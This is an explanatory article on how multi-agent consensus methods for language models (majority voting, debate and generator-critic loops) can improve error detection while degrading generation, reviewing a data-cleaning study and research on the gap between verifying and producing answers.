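# Why multi-agent consensus may degrade generation quality while improving error detection

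## What do consensus, generation and error detection mean here?

A large language model is a program that is trained on a very large body of text and answers a question by writing a continuation of it. In a multi-agent system, several running instances of such models, called agents, work on the same task. Each agent has its own instructions and sometimes tools such as a calculator. People usually run more than one agent because a second might catch mistakes that the first makes. Consensus, in the broad sense, is any rule that turns the outputs of several agents into one output. The agents may vote, they may read one another's answers and revise their own, or one agent may have to approve the work of another.

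A language model asked for a second opinion can, however, find mistakes well and still make the final answers worse. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (Parmar, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in the cleaning of data tables. A much smaller example from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows how the two can occur together. Two copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, a ChatGPT model of that time, had to work out how many people attended a concert if Courtney reports an audience of 48 and overstates the real figure by 20%. The answer is 40, since 40 plus 20% of 40 is 48. One copy answered 40, while the other took 20% off 48 and answered 38.4. Each then received the other's solution. The copy that had been right correctly replied that 38.4 was wrong, but then multiplied 48 by 0.8 and arrived at 38.4 itself.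 A round later, both copies had rounded this to 38 and agreed on it.

### Why one question gets several answers

Voting and discussion only make sense if agents can disagree, and even copies of a single model can disagree because each chooses its words partly at random. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks the next token by what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice. Each choice depends on the text so far, so one unlikely token early in a calculation can change everything after it.

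Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The program divides each token's score by the temperature, takes the exponential, and scales the results so that they add up to 1. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being chosen at temperature 1 and an 88% chance at temperature 0.5. That chance approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Experimenters often exclude unlikely tokens as well. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran their agents at temperature 1.0 but used nucleus sampling, which limited the choice to the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability.

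In theory, temperature zero removes the variation, but in practice some remains for hardware-related reasons, such as the way graphics processors carry out many operations at once. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that exact repeats of a prompt at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with gpt-4o-mini and 9% with llama3.1-8b, while at 0.7 almost every run differed. Outputs with different wording can still give the same answer, so a group of agents can make the same mistake in different words. Users cannot set GPT-5's temperature, yet in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) three runs of it on one task all had a success rate near 96%.

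### Three forms of consensus

Du and colleagues, for example, used the question "What is 4 + 23 × 6 + 24 − 24 × 12?" The multiplications come first and give 138 and 288, so the answer is 4 + 138 + 24 − 288 = −122.

The simplest form of consensus is the majority vote. Suppose five agents work independently and answer −122, −244, −122, 1944 and −122. (An agent gets 1944 by working strictly from left to right.) The vote returns −122, the most common answer. The winner needs more votes than any other answer, but not a majority. When all the attempts come from one model, the method is called self-consistency. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it. The model is prompted to write out its reasoning, a number of reasoning paths are sampled (40 in the main experiments), and the most frequent final answer is kept, regardless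 of the reasoning behind it. Wang and colleagues hypothesised that sound reasoning tends to reach the same answer by different routes, while faulty reasoning leads to a spread of answers.

In a majority vote, agents don't read each other's answers or rewrite any of them. The vote selects the most common of the answers they have already given. This requires answers that can match exactly, as numbers can, but summaries of the same newspaper article almost never do. Wang and colleagues therefore limited the method to questions with a fixed set of answers, though they thought it could extend to free text given a good measure of whether two texts agree. Choi and colleagues found no straightforward way to vote on news summaries, so they reported the score of the best single agent instead.

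In a debate, agents read one another's answers and may revise their own. Du and colleagues published the transcript for this sum. One agent began with −244 and the other with −122. The program pasted each agent's reply into the other's next prompt and asked for an updated answer, advising each to use the other's opinion carefully. The agent that had written −244 worked through the multiplications and got −122. The other agent repeated −122, and a third round changed neither answer. Most of their experiments used three agents and two rounds. They could lengthen a debate by changing the prompt so that agents held more firmly to their own solutions. Agents usually ended up agreeing, but not always on the right answer, as the concert problem shows.

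This procedure requires every agent to write a new answer in every round, including the agents that were already right. Choi and colleagues formally define a debate as a series of update rounds followed by a vote, so a debate with zero rounds is a majority vote. Any benefit or harm from the discussion itself must therefore appear as a difference between the vote before the first round and the vote after the last.

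The literature does not use these terms uniformly. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker et al., 2025) reserves "consensus" for discussions that continue until enough agents accept one shared solution, where "enough" can mean more than half (majority), more than 66% (supermajority) or all (unanimity). It contrasts this with voting, in which agents choose among several solutions. However, its agents vote only after three turns of discussion, so the answers they choose among may already have been revised, unlike in a vote that replaces discussion.

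In the remaining form, a generator writes an answer, a critic examines it and returns objections, and the generator revises. The loop ends when the critic accepts the answer, which takes the place of a vote, or when the rounds run out. For the sum above, the generator might answer −244, the critic might point out that the products are 138 and 288 and that the total cannot be −244, and the generator might then correct its answer to −122. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) distinguishes such loops by the source of the criticism: the same model under a different prompt, a second model, or a tool such as a calculator or software tests. It adds that systems in use tend to settle after one or two passes.

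In this arrangement, the generator rewrites an answer only if the critic rejects it. Answers the critic accepts stay unchanged, a protection that debate does not offer. But suppose the generator starts with the correct answer, −122, and the critic, working from left to right, objects that the result should be 1944. If the generator complies, the system loses a correct answer that a single agent would have kept.

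Real designs mix these forms. In the debate method *PEAR* (2026), each message between agents is a critique with a verdict and a justification. The agent that receives it writes a revised answer and marks each critique as accepted or rejected. Because the judgement of an answer and the change to it are recorded separately, it is possible to see which went wrong.

### Producing, judging and repairing

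Generation, verification and repair call for different abilities. The generator produces an answer. A verifier, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, judges whether that answer is right. Repair means replacing an answer that a verifier has judged wrong with a right one. A critic is a verifier whose objections the generator has to act on, so its work leads directly into repair. The distinction between error detection and error repair is older than language models. Parmar and colleagues point out that data management research has long treated them as separate problems.

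Error detection ends with the verdict, so it has succeeded once a verifier flags −244 as wrong. The verdict may be valuable even if nobody corrects the answer, because the system's operator can withhold it, warn the user, pass the question to a person or fall back on another candidate. Improving the generator's output also requires a better answer, which the verdict alone rarely supplies. Rejecting "true" on a true-or-false question leaves only "false", but rejecting −244 on an arithmetic question rules out just one integer.

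Revision can rescue a wrong answer by correcting it, or damage a right answer by making it wrong. Otherwise, it leaves a right answer right or a wrong answer wrong. In the concert problem, the agent correctly rejected a wrong answer but the revision damaged a right one, so a score for judging alone would have recorded a success and missed the damage.

Agents can reach consensus on an answer or on a verdict about an answer. Five agents might vote on what the sum is, or on whether −244 is correct. The second vote has two possible outcomes and doesn't change the answer's text. A claim that consensus "helps" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of vote the agents took and whether anyone rewrote an answer afterwards.

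### How to score a verifier

Suppose a generator answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly. A verifier without the answer key flags 30 of the answers as wrong. Comparing the flags with the key gives the following counts.

| | Flagged as wrong | Accepted as right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Answer is right | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Recall is the share of wrong answers that the verifier flags (14 of 20, or 70%). The false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that it flags (16 of 80, or 20%). Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong (14 of 30, or 47%). Precision matters to anyone who acts on the flags without knowing which answers are right, because more than half of the flagged answers in this batch were correct.

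Recall alone is easy to inflate, since a verifier that flags every answer reaches 100%. F1 combines recall and precision into one number by taking their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For the table, F1 is 0.56. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a verifier that flags all 100 answers, with 100% recall and 20% precision, has an F1 of only 0.33. An ordinary average would give it 0.60.

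Why not simply count correct verdicts? The verifier in the table judged 78 of the 100 answers correctly (14 flagged errors and 64 accepted right answers), so its accuracy is 78%. Now consider a verifier that accepts everything without looking. It is correct about all 80 right answers and scores 80%. By accuracy it is the better verifier, although it has not found a single error. Its recall is zero. The trouble is that right answers outnumber wrong ones by four to one, and accuracy gives most of its weight to the larger group. The better the generator, the worse the problem becomes: with 95 right answers in 100, blind acceptance scores 95%. (Accuracy in this sense also needs keeping apart from the generator's own accuracy, which is 80% whatever the verifier does.)

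F1 is also a flawed way to compare experiments, because it depends on how many of the answers are wrong. If 50 answers in a batch of 100 are wrong, the same verifier, with its recall of 70% and false-alarm rate of 20%, flags 35 wrong answers and 10 right ones. Its precision rises to 78% and its F1 to 0.74, though its judgement has not improved. If only 5 of the 100 answers are wrong, precision falls to about 16% and F1 to about 0.25.

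F1 also depends on which class the experimenter treats as the target. The figures above target wrong answers. If right answers are the target instead, the same verdicts in the table give a precision of 64 out of 70, a recall of 64 out of 80 and an F1 of 0.85. Recall and the false-alarm rate, reported together, are safer for comparing studies, because each uses only one row of the table and so does not change merely because the mix of right and wrong answers does.

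None of these scores measures what the generator does with the flags. Suppose it rewrites all 30 flagged answers, corrects 7 of the 14 wrong ones and introduces errors into 8 of the 16 right ones. The batch then has 79 correct answers instead of 80, but the verifier's recall is still 70%.

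## What did the study that measured both effects find?

Data cleaning means finding and correcting the errors in a table before analysis. Typical errors are misspelt names, dates in mixed formats and text in a column of numbers. The work involves both detection and generation, so Parmar and colleagues at Meta could test a critic on both. They reported in June 2026 that the critic improved error detection but worsened the writing of cleaning instructions. Their evidence for better detection is much stronger than their evidence for worse instructions, and in one experiment the critic greatly improved results on a task that is itself a form of generation.

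### The critic, the tasks and the scores

The generator received a table and a task and proposed an output as a structured list. The critic checked each item against the table and returned a verdict (accept, reject or revise) with its evidence. The generator then revised the list, for up to three rounds. Parmar and colleagues call this procedure debate, although only the generator writes answers. Their standard instructions gave the critic an incentive to find errors. It had to decide whether each proposed change addressed a real problem, work through how the change would affect the data, challenge edge cases and look for problems the generator had missed. The prompts called the two "Agent A" and "Agent B" because critics softened their objections when the prompts named the roles.

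For comparison, a single agent did the same tasks. The models were Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek's R1, all at temperature zero.

The generation tasks came from *AutoDCWorkflow* by Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), a benchmark of 142 cleaning jobs on tables into which its creators had inserted errors. Each job has a purpose, such as identifying the main types of facility that food inspectors placed at the highest risk level. On the dirty table, a query for these types returns "SCHOOOL, RESTUARANT, school, GROCRY STORE". The agent has to write a workflow, a sequence of operations such as converting a column to capitals or merging misspelt variants. After a good workflow, the same query returns the three types, correctly spelt.

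Li and colleagues scored workflows by whether the cleaned table gave the right answer to the query, how closely its values matched a hand-cleaned table, and how closely the operations matched a human's. Parmar and colleagues mainly used a narrower score, factual consistency, which is the share of operations that target columns that exist. A workflow of four operations, one of which targets a "Grade" column that the table doesn't have, scores 0.75. An operation that wrongly changes values in a real column doesn't lower the score. They also measured cell accuracy, the share of cells that match the clean table after a program has run the workflow, but they report it only for Claude. They describe the benchmark somewhat differently too, listing university, housing and employee records among its subjects, while Li and colleagues list menus, dishes, flights, loans, hospitals and food inspections.

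To test error detection, Parmar and colleagues used 100 tables with known errors from *MaTElDa* by Ahmadi, Speckmann and colleagues (2025), which introduced a method for finding errors across many tables at once. The agent had to list the faulty cells. Each correctly flagged cell counted as a hit, so precision, recall and F1 apply directly.

They also drew 200 questions from *MMTU* by Xing, He and colleagues (2025), a collection of 28,136 questions about tables. The sample had 50 questions each on detecting errors, filling in missing values (imputation), deciding whether two records describe the same thing, and matching the columns of one table to those of another.

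### Did the critic make workflows worse?

The table gives the main results, with workflow scores on the left and detection scores on the right. Each workflow score is an average over 50 tasks, except Gemini's, which is an average over only 20.

| Model | Factual consistency, alone | With critic | Detection F1, alone | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.871 | 0.855 | 0.191 | 0.465 |
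| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.796 | 0.667 | 0.078 | 0.388 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.912 | 0.785 | 0.150 | 0.226 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.800 | 0.645 | 0.145 | 0.219 |

Factual consistency fell for every model, by 1.6 to 15.5 points. With the critic, Claude also used about four times as many tokens per task, and DeepSeek used more than seven times as many.

None of these falls was statistically significant after Parmar and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. (Making many comparisons raises the chance of finding a difference by luck, so the correction requires stronger evidence for each one.) For Claude, the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 4. But the experiment was small, so the lack of significance is only weak evidence against a real loss. Parmar and colleagues calculated that 50 tasks gave them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.40 standard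 deviations. The falls for Qwen3 and DeepSeek were 0.38 and 0.42 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of that size.

A later test did find a significant loss. As a control for an experiment in which the critic could run code, Parmar and colleagues compared Claude alone with Claude plus an ordinary critic on 84 workflow tasks. Factual consistency fell from 0.814 to 0.743, or 7.0 points. This isn't an independent confirmation, though. In another comparison, on 100 tasks, the same kind of critic lowered Claude's score by 6.7 points, a loss the paper doesn't mark as significant after correction. The benchmark has only 142 tasks, so at least 42 appear in both comparisons. Claude's score without a critic also varied between 0.78 and 0.87 depending on the tasks, a much larger difference than the 1.6-point fall in the main experiment.

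The averages also don't show where the losses occurred. With the critic, the number of workflows scoring zero rose from 4 to 9 for Qwen3, from 7 to 10 for DeepSeek, and from 0 to 2 for Claude, although Claude's perfect scores also rose, from 22 to 28. Gemini's zeros rose from 3 to 6 out of 20, matching the number of tasks in each condition on which it returned a partial or empty output. If those are the same tasks, its average on the rest was about 0.94 alone and 0.95 with the critic. Gemini's loss would then come entirely from outputs it failed to complete, with no sign that the critic had misled it about the table.

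The cell accuracy results are harder to reconcile with the claim that the critic harms generation. Claude's cell accuracy was 0.894 alone and 0.899 with the critic. Parmar and colleagues ran seven versions of the debate with Claude, varying whether the prompts hid the agents' roles and how much of the table each agent saw. All seven scored lower than the single agent on factual consistency (0.776 to 0.855), but six scored higher on cell accuracy (0.898 to 0.946), and the seventh, which masked columns, scored 0.879. The differences in cell accuracy are mostly small and share a single baseline, so they don't show that the critic made the tables more accurate, though there is little sign that it made them less accurate.

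Both scores can be right because the program skipped operations that failed, such as those on columns that don't exist, and went on to the next. With the critic, the share of Claude's operations that ran fell from 72% to 63%, but the failed operations didn't change the table. The program recognised only about 20 kinds of operation, so it may also have skipped some useful ones. Cell accuracy is also a blunt measure of cleaning because it covers every cell, including those that were clean from the start. The study didn't measure whether the three models with large falls in factual consistency produced worse tables.

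Imputation is a better test of whether criticism spoils correct answers, since each question has one correct value. Claude's score on the 50 imputation questions fell from 0.76 to 0.64, as the revisions made seven right answers wrong and corrected one wrong answer. If revisions were equally likely to spoil or correct an answer, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so this result isn't conclusive either, but here the lower score does reflect more wrong answers. Qwen3's imputation score also fell, from 0.58 to 0.52, while DeepSeek's results were mixed.

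### How much better was error detection?

The gain in Claude's detection is the firmest result in the study. F1 rose by 27 points (95% confidence interval 22 to 33). It was higher with the critic on 80 of the 100 tables and lower on 11. Precision rose from 0.279 to 0.685, and recall from 0.172 to 0.441.

Parmar and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to pruning, in which the critic rejects cells that the generator has wrongly flagged. Pruning can explain the higher precision but not the higher recall, because removing flags never uncovers an error. Suppose a table has 100 faulty cells and an agent checks it with Claude's average precision and recall. Alone, it flags about 62 cells, of which 17 are faulty. A perfect critic that only pruned would remove the 45 false alarms and leave the 17 correct flags. Precision would be 100%, but recall would still be 17% and F1 would be only 0.29. With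 the actual critic, the agent flags about as many cells as it did alone (64), but 44 of them are faulty.

So at least some of the gain must come from errors that the generator didn't flag at first. The critic, which was instructed to look for missed problems, may have found them, or the generator may have found them when it rechecked the table. Or Claude's output without the critic may sometimes have been unusable, as Gemini's was.

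Adding a critic appeared to raise Gemini's F1 by 31 points, more than it raised Claude's. However, the single agent had scored zero on 87 of the 100 tables because its output was not valid JSON, the structured text format the scoring program expected. When Parmar and colleagues gave the single agent stricter formatting instructions, its F1 rose from 0.078 to 0.374, only 0.014 below the score with the critic. Almost all of Gemini's apparent improvement in detection therefore came from better formatting.

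F1 rose by 7 to 8 points for Qwen3 and DeepSeek. Both gains were significant, but both models still performed poorly with the critic, scoring 0.226 and 0.219. The size of Claude's gain is uncertain, because its F1 without a critic was 0.191 in the main experiment and 0.301 in a later one. Parmar and colleagues attribute such differences to different sets of tasks. Against the higher baseline, the same adversarial critic added 18.5 points, which is still a large gain but a third smaller than in the main experiment.

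The main tables had at most 100 rows. On 15 tables with 10,000 rows, which the agents read in blocks of 500, Claude's gain shrank to 10 points, though the critic still raised F1 on 11 of them. Qwen3 and DeepSeek found almost no errors at that size, with or without a critic. On the error-detection questions from MMTU, Claude improved only from 0.82 to 0.84, Qwen3 from 0.52 to 0.64 and DeepSeek from 0.60 to 0.64, and none of these changes was individually significant.

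Three of the four models came out in the first half of 2025. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which tested newer models on code and logic problems, also found an uneven benefit. Debate led to better verdicts than a single adviser in three of five model pairings, including Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge, and made almost no difference in the other two.

### Would several independent attempts have done as well?

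A debate takes several passes over the same table, so the gain might come from the extra passes rather than the criticism. To test this, Parmar and colleagues had Claude examine each table five times independently, at temperature 0.7, and kept the cells that a majority of the attempts flagged. This vote had an F1 of 0.176, slightly below the 0.191 of a single attempt. A vote among three attempts had an F1 of 0.178.

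The vote was even slightly worse than the average of the five attempts that went into it (0.187). The attempts differed, but they tended to overlook the same errors. If only one of the five flags a faulty cell, the vote discards that flag. Majority voting therefore suited this task badly, because the single agent's main weakness was missing more than four in five errors.

The control shows that repetition followed by a majority vote can't account for the gain, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of criticism. The five attempts used about 12,500 tokens per table, while the debate used about 28,600. The attempts also used the single agent's instructions, whereas the debate added instructions to look for missed problems. A fairer comparison would be with a single agent that receives the debate's instructions, checks its own list, and can use as many tokens.

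### What happened in the transcripts?

Parmar and colleagues call the loss on generation tasks critique-induced confusion. They attribute this to the critic raising objections that have no basis in the data and the generator accepting them. For example, a workflow might correctly merge the misspelt facility types, but the critic objects that it fails to standardise the inspection dates when the table has no inspection date column. A generator that accepts this objection will add the unnecessary operation.

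They examined the transcripts of 50 workflow tasks to see how often this happened. With the standard adversarial instructions, the critic raised an average of 23.5 points per task that the generator could act on, and the generator agreed with 95.3% of them. Of the operations that the debate added to the workflows, 48.1% addressed real problems in the data and 51.9% were hallucinated. A generator that accepts nearly every point can't separate the valid ones from the hallucinated ones, so the critic's mistakes reach the output almost unfiltered.

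The damage took the form of unnecessary cleaning. Workflows grew from an average of 10.3 operations to 13.3. They still targeted about 79% of the columns that needed cleaning, but the share of targeted columns that needed it fell from 46% to 35%, which means the generator interfered with more columns that were fine.

This doesn't fit well with the paper's explanation that the generator also withdraws correct operations. If it had often done so, it should have missed more of the columns that needed cleaning. But column counts can't rule this out, because a column may need two operations, and the count stays the same if the generator drops only one. The generator also accepted about 22 objections per task, but the workflow grew by only three operations, so many of the objections must have changed or replaced existing steps, or repeated earlier points.

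Parmar and colleagues also found that the critic did more harm on easy tasks. Factual consistency fell by 6.3 points where Claude alone had scored at least 0.95 and rose by 3.2 points where it had scored below 0.60. They take this as evidence that criticism does more damage when there is more correct work to damage. They may be right, but the pattern would appear even with a useless critic. A workflow that scores close to 1 can fall much further than it can rise, so any second attempt will tend to score lower. Likewise, a workflow that starts with a poor score will tend to improve. A comparison with a second attempt made without criticism would show how much of the difference the critic caused.

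### Do better instructions solve the problem?

The standard critic is so aggressive that its instructions might be at fault. Parmar and colleagues therefore tested six sets of instructions with Claude. The top row of the table shows the score without a critic, and the other rows show the change in percentage points.

| Critic's instructions | Workflows (factual consistency) | Imputation (exact match) | Faulty cells, MaTElDa (F1) | Error detection, MMTU (F1) |
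|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 0.799 | 0.785 | 0.301 | 0.760 |
| Adversarial: challenge every claim | −6.7 | −2.0 | +18.5 | −2.0 |
| Adversarial wording removed | −7.4 | −3.0 | +21.9 | +1.0 |
| Check the facts | −2.9 | −1.5 | +12.3 | +1.0 |
| Be a constructive collaborator | −2.8 | −1.5 | +27.2 | +4.0 |
| Work through a checklist | +1.2 | −10.5 | +12.6 | 0.0 |
| Minimal instructions | +1.1 | −6.5 | +22.6 | −16.0 |

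Ten of the twelve results for generation are negative, while every critic improved the detection of faulty cells in the MaTElDa tables. Parmar and colleagues conclude that the confusion comes from the structure of the task and that no wording will remove it. The losses are fairly consistent, but they mark none of them as significant, and the critics that only checked facts or acted as collaborators lowered scores by less than 3 points on either generation task. Six prompts failed to produce a clear improvement in generation, but this doesn't show that no prompt could.

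Debate also helped detection less consistently than the paper claims. The critic with minimal instructions lost 16 points on the MMTU error-detection questions, the largest loss in the table. The ranking of the critics is also shaky, because the three with the largest gains on the MaTElDa tables were tested on only 20 tables, while the others were tested on 100.

The checklist critic shows how a sensible check can go wrong. One item on its list was whether a value exists in the table. This check makes sense for a cell that an agent has flagged as faulty, but in imputation the agent has to supply a missing value, which often appears nowhere in the table. The critic wrongly rejected 66.3% of valid answers on these grounds, and imputation had its worst result, a loss of 10.5 points. On workflows, the critic had the best result of the six. It made only about three criticisms per task there, against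 23.5 for the adversarial critic, so the generator had far fewer bad suggestions to accept.

### Why did repairing cells benefit?

Parmar and colleagues found that adding a critic improved the repair of faulty cells in the MaTElDa tables. Claude's F1 for repair rose from 0.206 to 0.467 and was higher on 76 of the 100 tables, while Qwen3's rose from 0.136 to 0.238. Claude's gain is almost as large as its gain in detection and has equally strong statistical support. If criticism helps detection and harms generation, repair should have become worse, because the agent has to write a new value for each faulty cell.

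Repair was one of four tasks designed to find out what determines whether a critic helps. In another, the agent had to locate a single error, and Claude's accuracy hardly changed (0.672 alone and 0.674 with the critic). The other two involved profiling, or describing the data in a table. When the agent had to give a single answer about the table, adding the critic lowered Claude's accuracy from 0.920 to 0.770. When it had to give several, F1 fell from 0.537 to 0.519. Qwen3 showed the same pattern, with a clear gain only on repair.

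The authors conclude that the critic helps when it can check each item of the output separately against the table. If a generator changes "RESTUARANT" to "RESTAURANT", the critic can compare that cell with the other entries in the column, and a wrong objection to that repair doesn't affect the others. No single cell can settle a dispute over a general description of the table, and one operation in a workflow may depend on the result of another. On this view, a critic should help even with generation if the text breaks down into claims it can look up. Parmar and colleagues built this idea into a formula for when debate helps and compared it with 19 published results.

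The repair experiment supports this explanation but doesn't rule out two others. An agent has to find a faulty cell before it can fix it, and Claude's scores for repair (0.206 and 0.467) are almost identical to its scores for detection (0.191 and 0.465). The critic may therefore have helped only with finding the errors, and the corrections may have been easy once the agent knew where to look. To measure correction separately from detection, an experimenter could tell the agents which cells are faulty and score only the new values.

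Claude's performance without the critic also complicates the interpretation. The critic helped most on detection and repair, where Claude alone did worst, with an F1 of about 0.2. On every other task in the main experiments, Claude started above 0.5 and no gain was significant. Locating a single error should be easy to check against the table, yet the critic made no difference there, and Claude's accuracy had started at 0.672. When most of the output is wrong, a critic has far more to correct and much less correct work to spoil. To separate the effect of starting performance from that of ease of checking, the experiment would need a task that is easy to check but that the generator already does well, and one that is hard to check but that it does badly, each with enough cases to detect a moderate effect.

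## When is a flaw easier to recognise than a correct answer is to produce?

A critic can find faults well and still make answers worse only if judging and producing differ in difficulty. Judging is often easier because some answers take little work to check, a single flaw is enough to reject an answer, and a verdict has only two possible values. Each of these reasons has limits, and judging is harder than producing on some tasks.

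### Why judging can be easier

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a search. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order succeeds at the 23rd attempt, with 83. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97. As *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out, anyone who can check answers can also produce them by trying candidates until one passes, so the difference lies in how much work the search takes. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) similarly describes a proof as a path through a network of valid inferences, which the generator has to find and the verifier only has to follow.

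Not every answer to the same kind of question is easy to check, though. 8,053 is prime, so the right answer is that no such pair exists. A verifier who doubts this and doesn't know a faster test has to try all 24 primes below 90, as the generator did.

The second advantage is that a verifier can reject a solution after finding one wrong step, without knowing what the right step would have been. The generator has to get every step right. If it has an independent 98% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, it has only a 67% chance of getting the whole solution right (0.98²⁰). For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians graded 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad problems. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely right. Its errors weren't independent, because the graders also marked a step wrong if it built on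 an earlier mistake.

A longer solution gives a verifier more chances to find a real fault, but also more chances to object to a sound step, so by the same arithmetic a correct solution becomes harder to confirm. A verifier that wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps will reject 33% of flawless 20-step solutions.

A verifier also looks better than it is because it chooses between only two verdicts, "right" and "wrong", while an open question can have thousands of possible answers. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of a set of questions and gets the rest wrong. It then judges one proposed answer to each question, and half of these answers are right. It judges correctly where it knows the answer and guesses at random elsewhere, so it scores 40% plus half of 60%, or 70%. That is 30 points higher than its score for answering, although it used the same knowledge for both.

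A verifier can score points by always giving the more common verdict, so Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, subtract the score it would get that way. The corrected score can still overstate the verifier's ability, because wrong answers can sometimes be spotted without knowing what was asked. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, compared with 10% for guessing.

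### Measuring the gap in a single unit

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, avoid comparing two kinds of accuracy. They measure how much a verifier's judgements improve the generator's output. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers that a generator f produces, which is simply its accuracy when answers are either right or wrong. A verifier g scores the answers, and the program gives more weight to those with better scores. In the simplest case, it keeps the accepted answers and discards the rest. The generation-verification gap is the resulting change in quality:

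gap(f, g) = J(f, reweighted by g) − J(f)

When one model does both jobs, f and g are the same, and the gap measures how much the model can improve by selecting among its own answers.

Suppose the 100 answers in the earlier verifier table were all attempts at one question. The verifier accepted 64 of the 80 right answers and 6 of the 20 wrong ones, so 64 of the 70 accepted answers are right. Accuracy rises from 80% to 91.4%, a gap of 11.4 points. More generally, if a share p of the answers is right and the verifier accepts a share a of the right answers and b of the wrong ones, then

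gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The gap is positive only if the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. It is zero if the generator always succeeds or always fails, since selecting among its answers then can't change the accuracy. Even a perfect verifier therefore has no gap on a question the generator never gets right, so a gap near zero doesn't prove the model judges badly. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible. In the example, this is 11.4 out of 20 points, or 57%.

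To measure the gap, the study sampled 128 answers per question and had a model judge each answer once. It used Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. On mathematical word problems, the smallest models gained nothing from nearly all verification methods, even though some of their answers were right. When the verifier wrote out its reasoning before scoring, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in training. When different models were paired, a stronger verifier widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, because a stronger generator's remaining errors are harder to spot.

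They also tested sudoku on a four-by-four grid, where the verifier only has to confirm that no digit repeats in a row, column or block. Qwen-2 72B, the largest model in its family, produced a correct grid 8.8% of the time, and selection added 17 points. The versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing. A check that is trivial for a ten-line program may still be too hard for a language model.

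For most writing, no exact check exists. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that verifiers which take little compute and stay reliable when a generator optimises against them exist only where formal rules apply, as in proof checkers, running programs and games. Elsewhere, selecting among candidates gives a partial benefit. In the paper's simulation, selecting from 4,096 candidates with a verifier whose scores correlated at 0.5 with true quality achieved 50.2% of the improvement possible with a perfect verifier.

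### Does recognising a fact take less knowledge than recalling it?

A model can check a calculation such as 83 × 97 without having seen the answer before. To check that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it must either look the fact up or already know it, in which case it could have given the answer itself. For this reason, Song and colleagues expected no gap between answering and checking on trivia, and they found almost none. On the Natural Questions dataset, Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of the questions correctly, and selecting among its own answers changed this by less than a third of a percentage point.

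Davidson and colleagues found a gap between verifying and producing facts, but only at certain levels of exposure. They invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models from four families on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it, and for a time verification was well above chance while generation was near zero. As training continued, the gap usually closed. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, generation collapsed while verification declined more slowly.

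With too little exposure to a fact, a model can neither recall nor recognise it. With somewhat more, it can recognise the fact but not recall it, and with enough it can do both. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same order on real data. They did best on share prices, which many sources repeat, worse on old basketball scores, and worst on winning lottery numbers.

The size of the gap is harder to assess. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones, an average of 84%. Knowing half the scores and flipping a coin for the rest would give an average of 75%, so only about 9 of the 34 points between judging and answering need another explanation. Partial knowledge could explain those 9 points, since someone who remembers that the home team won easily can reject a narrow away win without knowing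 the score.

Song and colleagues probably found no gap partly because their verifier judged answers that the same model had written. A model that calls Sydney the capital of Australia probably does so because it associates the two, and the same association will make Sydney look right when it checks. Davidson and colleagues instead supplied wrong answers that the model had not written. Another likely reason is that a trivia dataset mixes well-known facts with obscure ones, while the gap should appear mainly among facts in between.

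When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version in the training data, the models switched to producing the new answer but still accepted the old one when verifying answers. Similarly, frontier models tested on weekly music charts were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held the same position a week earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten. Giving the models more time to reason did not meaningfully improve their overall accuracy at producing or verifying answers.

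### When judging is the harder job

Factoring also provides a case where generating an answer is easier than checking it. If the task is to write down a product of two large primes, the generator can choose the primes and multiply them. In a small example, it multiplies 83 by 97 and writes 8,051. A verifier that sees only 8,051 has to find the factors. The generator has the easier job because many answers are acceptable and it can choose one it knows how to build.

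A summary can be easier to write than to judge, because the writer can leave out whatever it is unsure about, whereas a judge has to assess every claim. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to pick the right summary of a news article from several candidates. It was always right when the other candidates were obviously off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People remained accurate in both cases.

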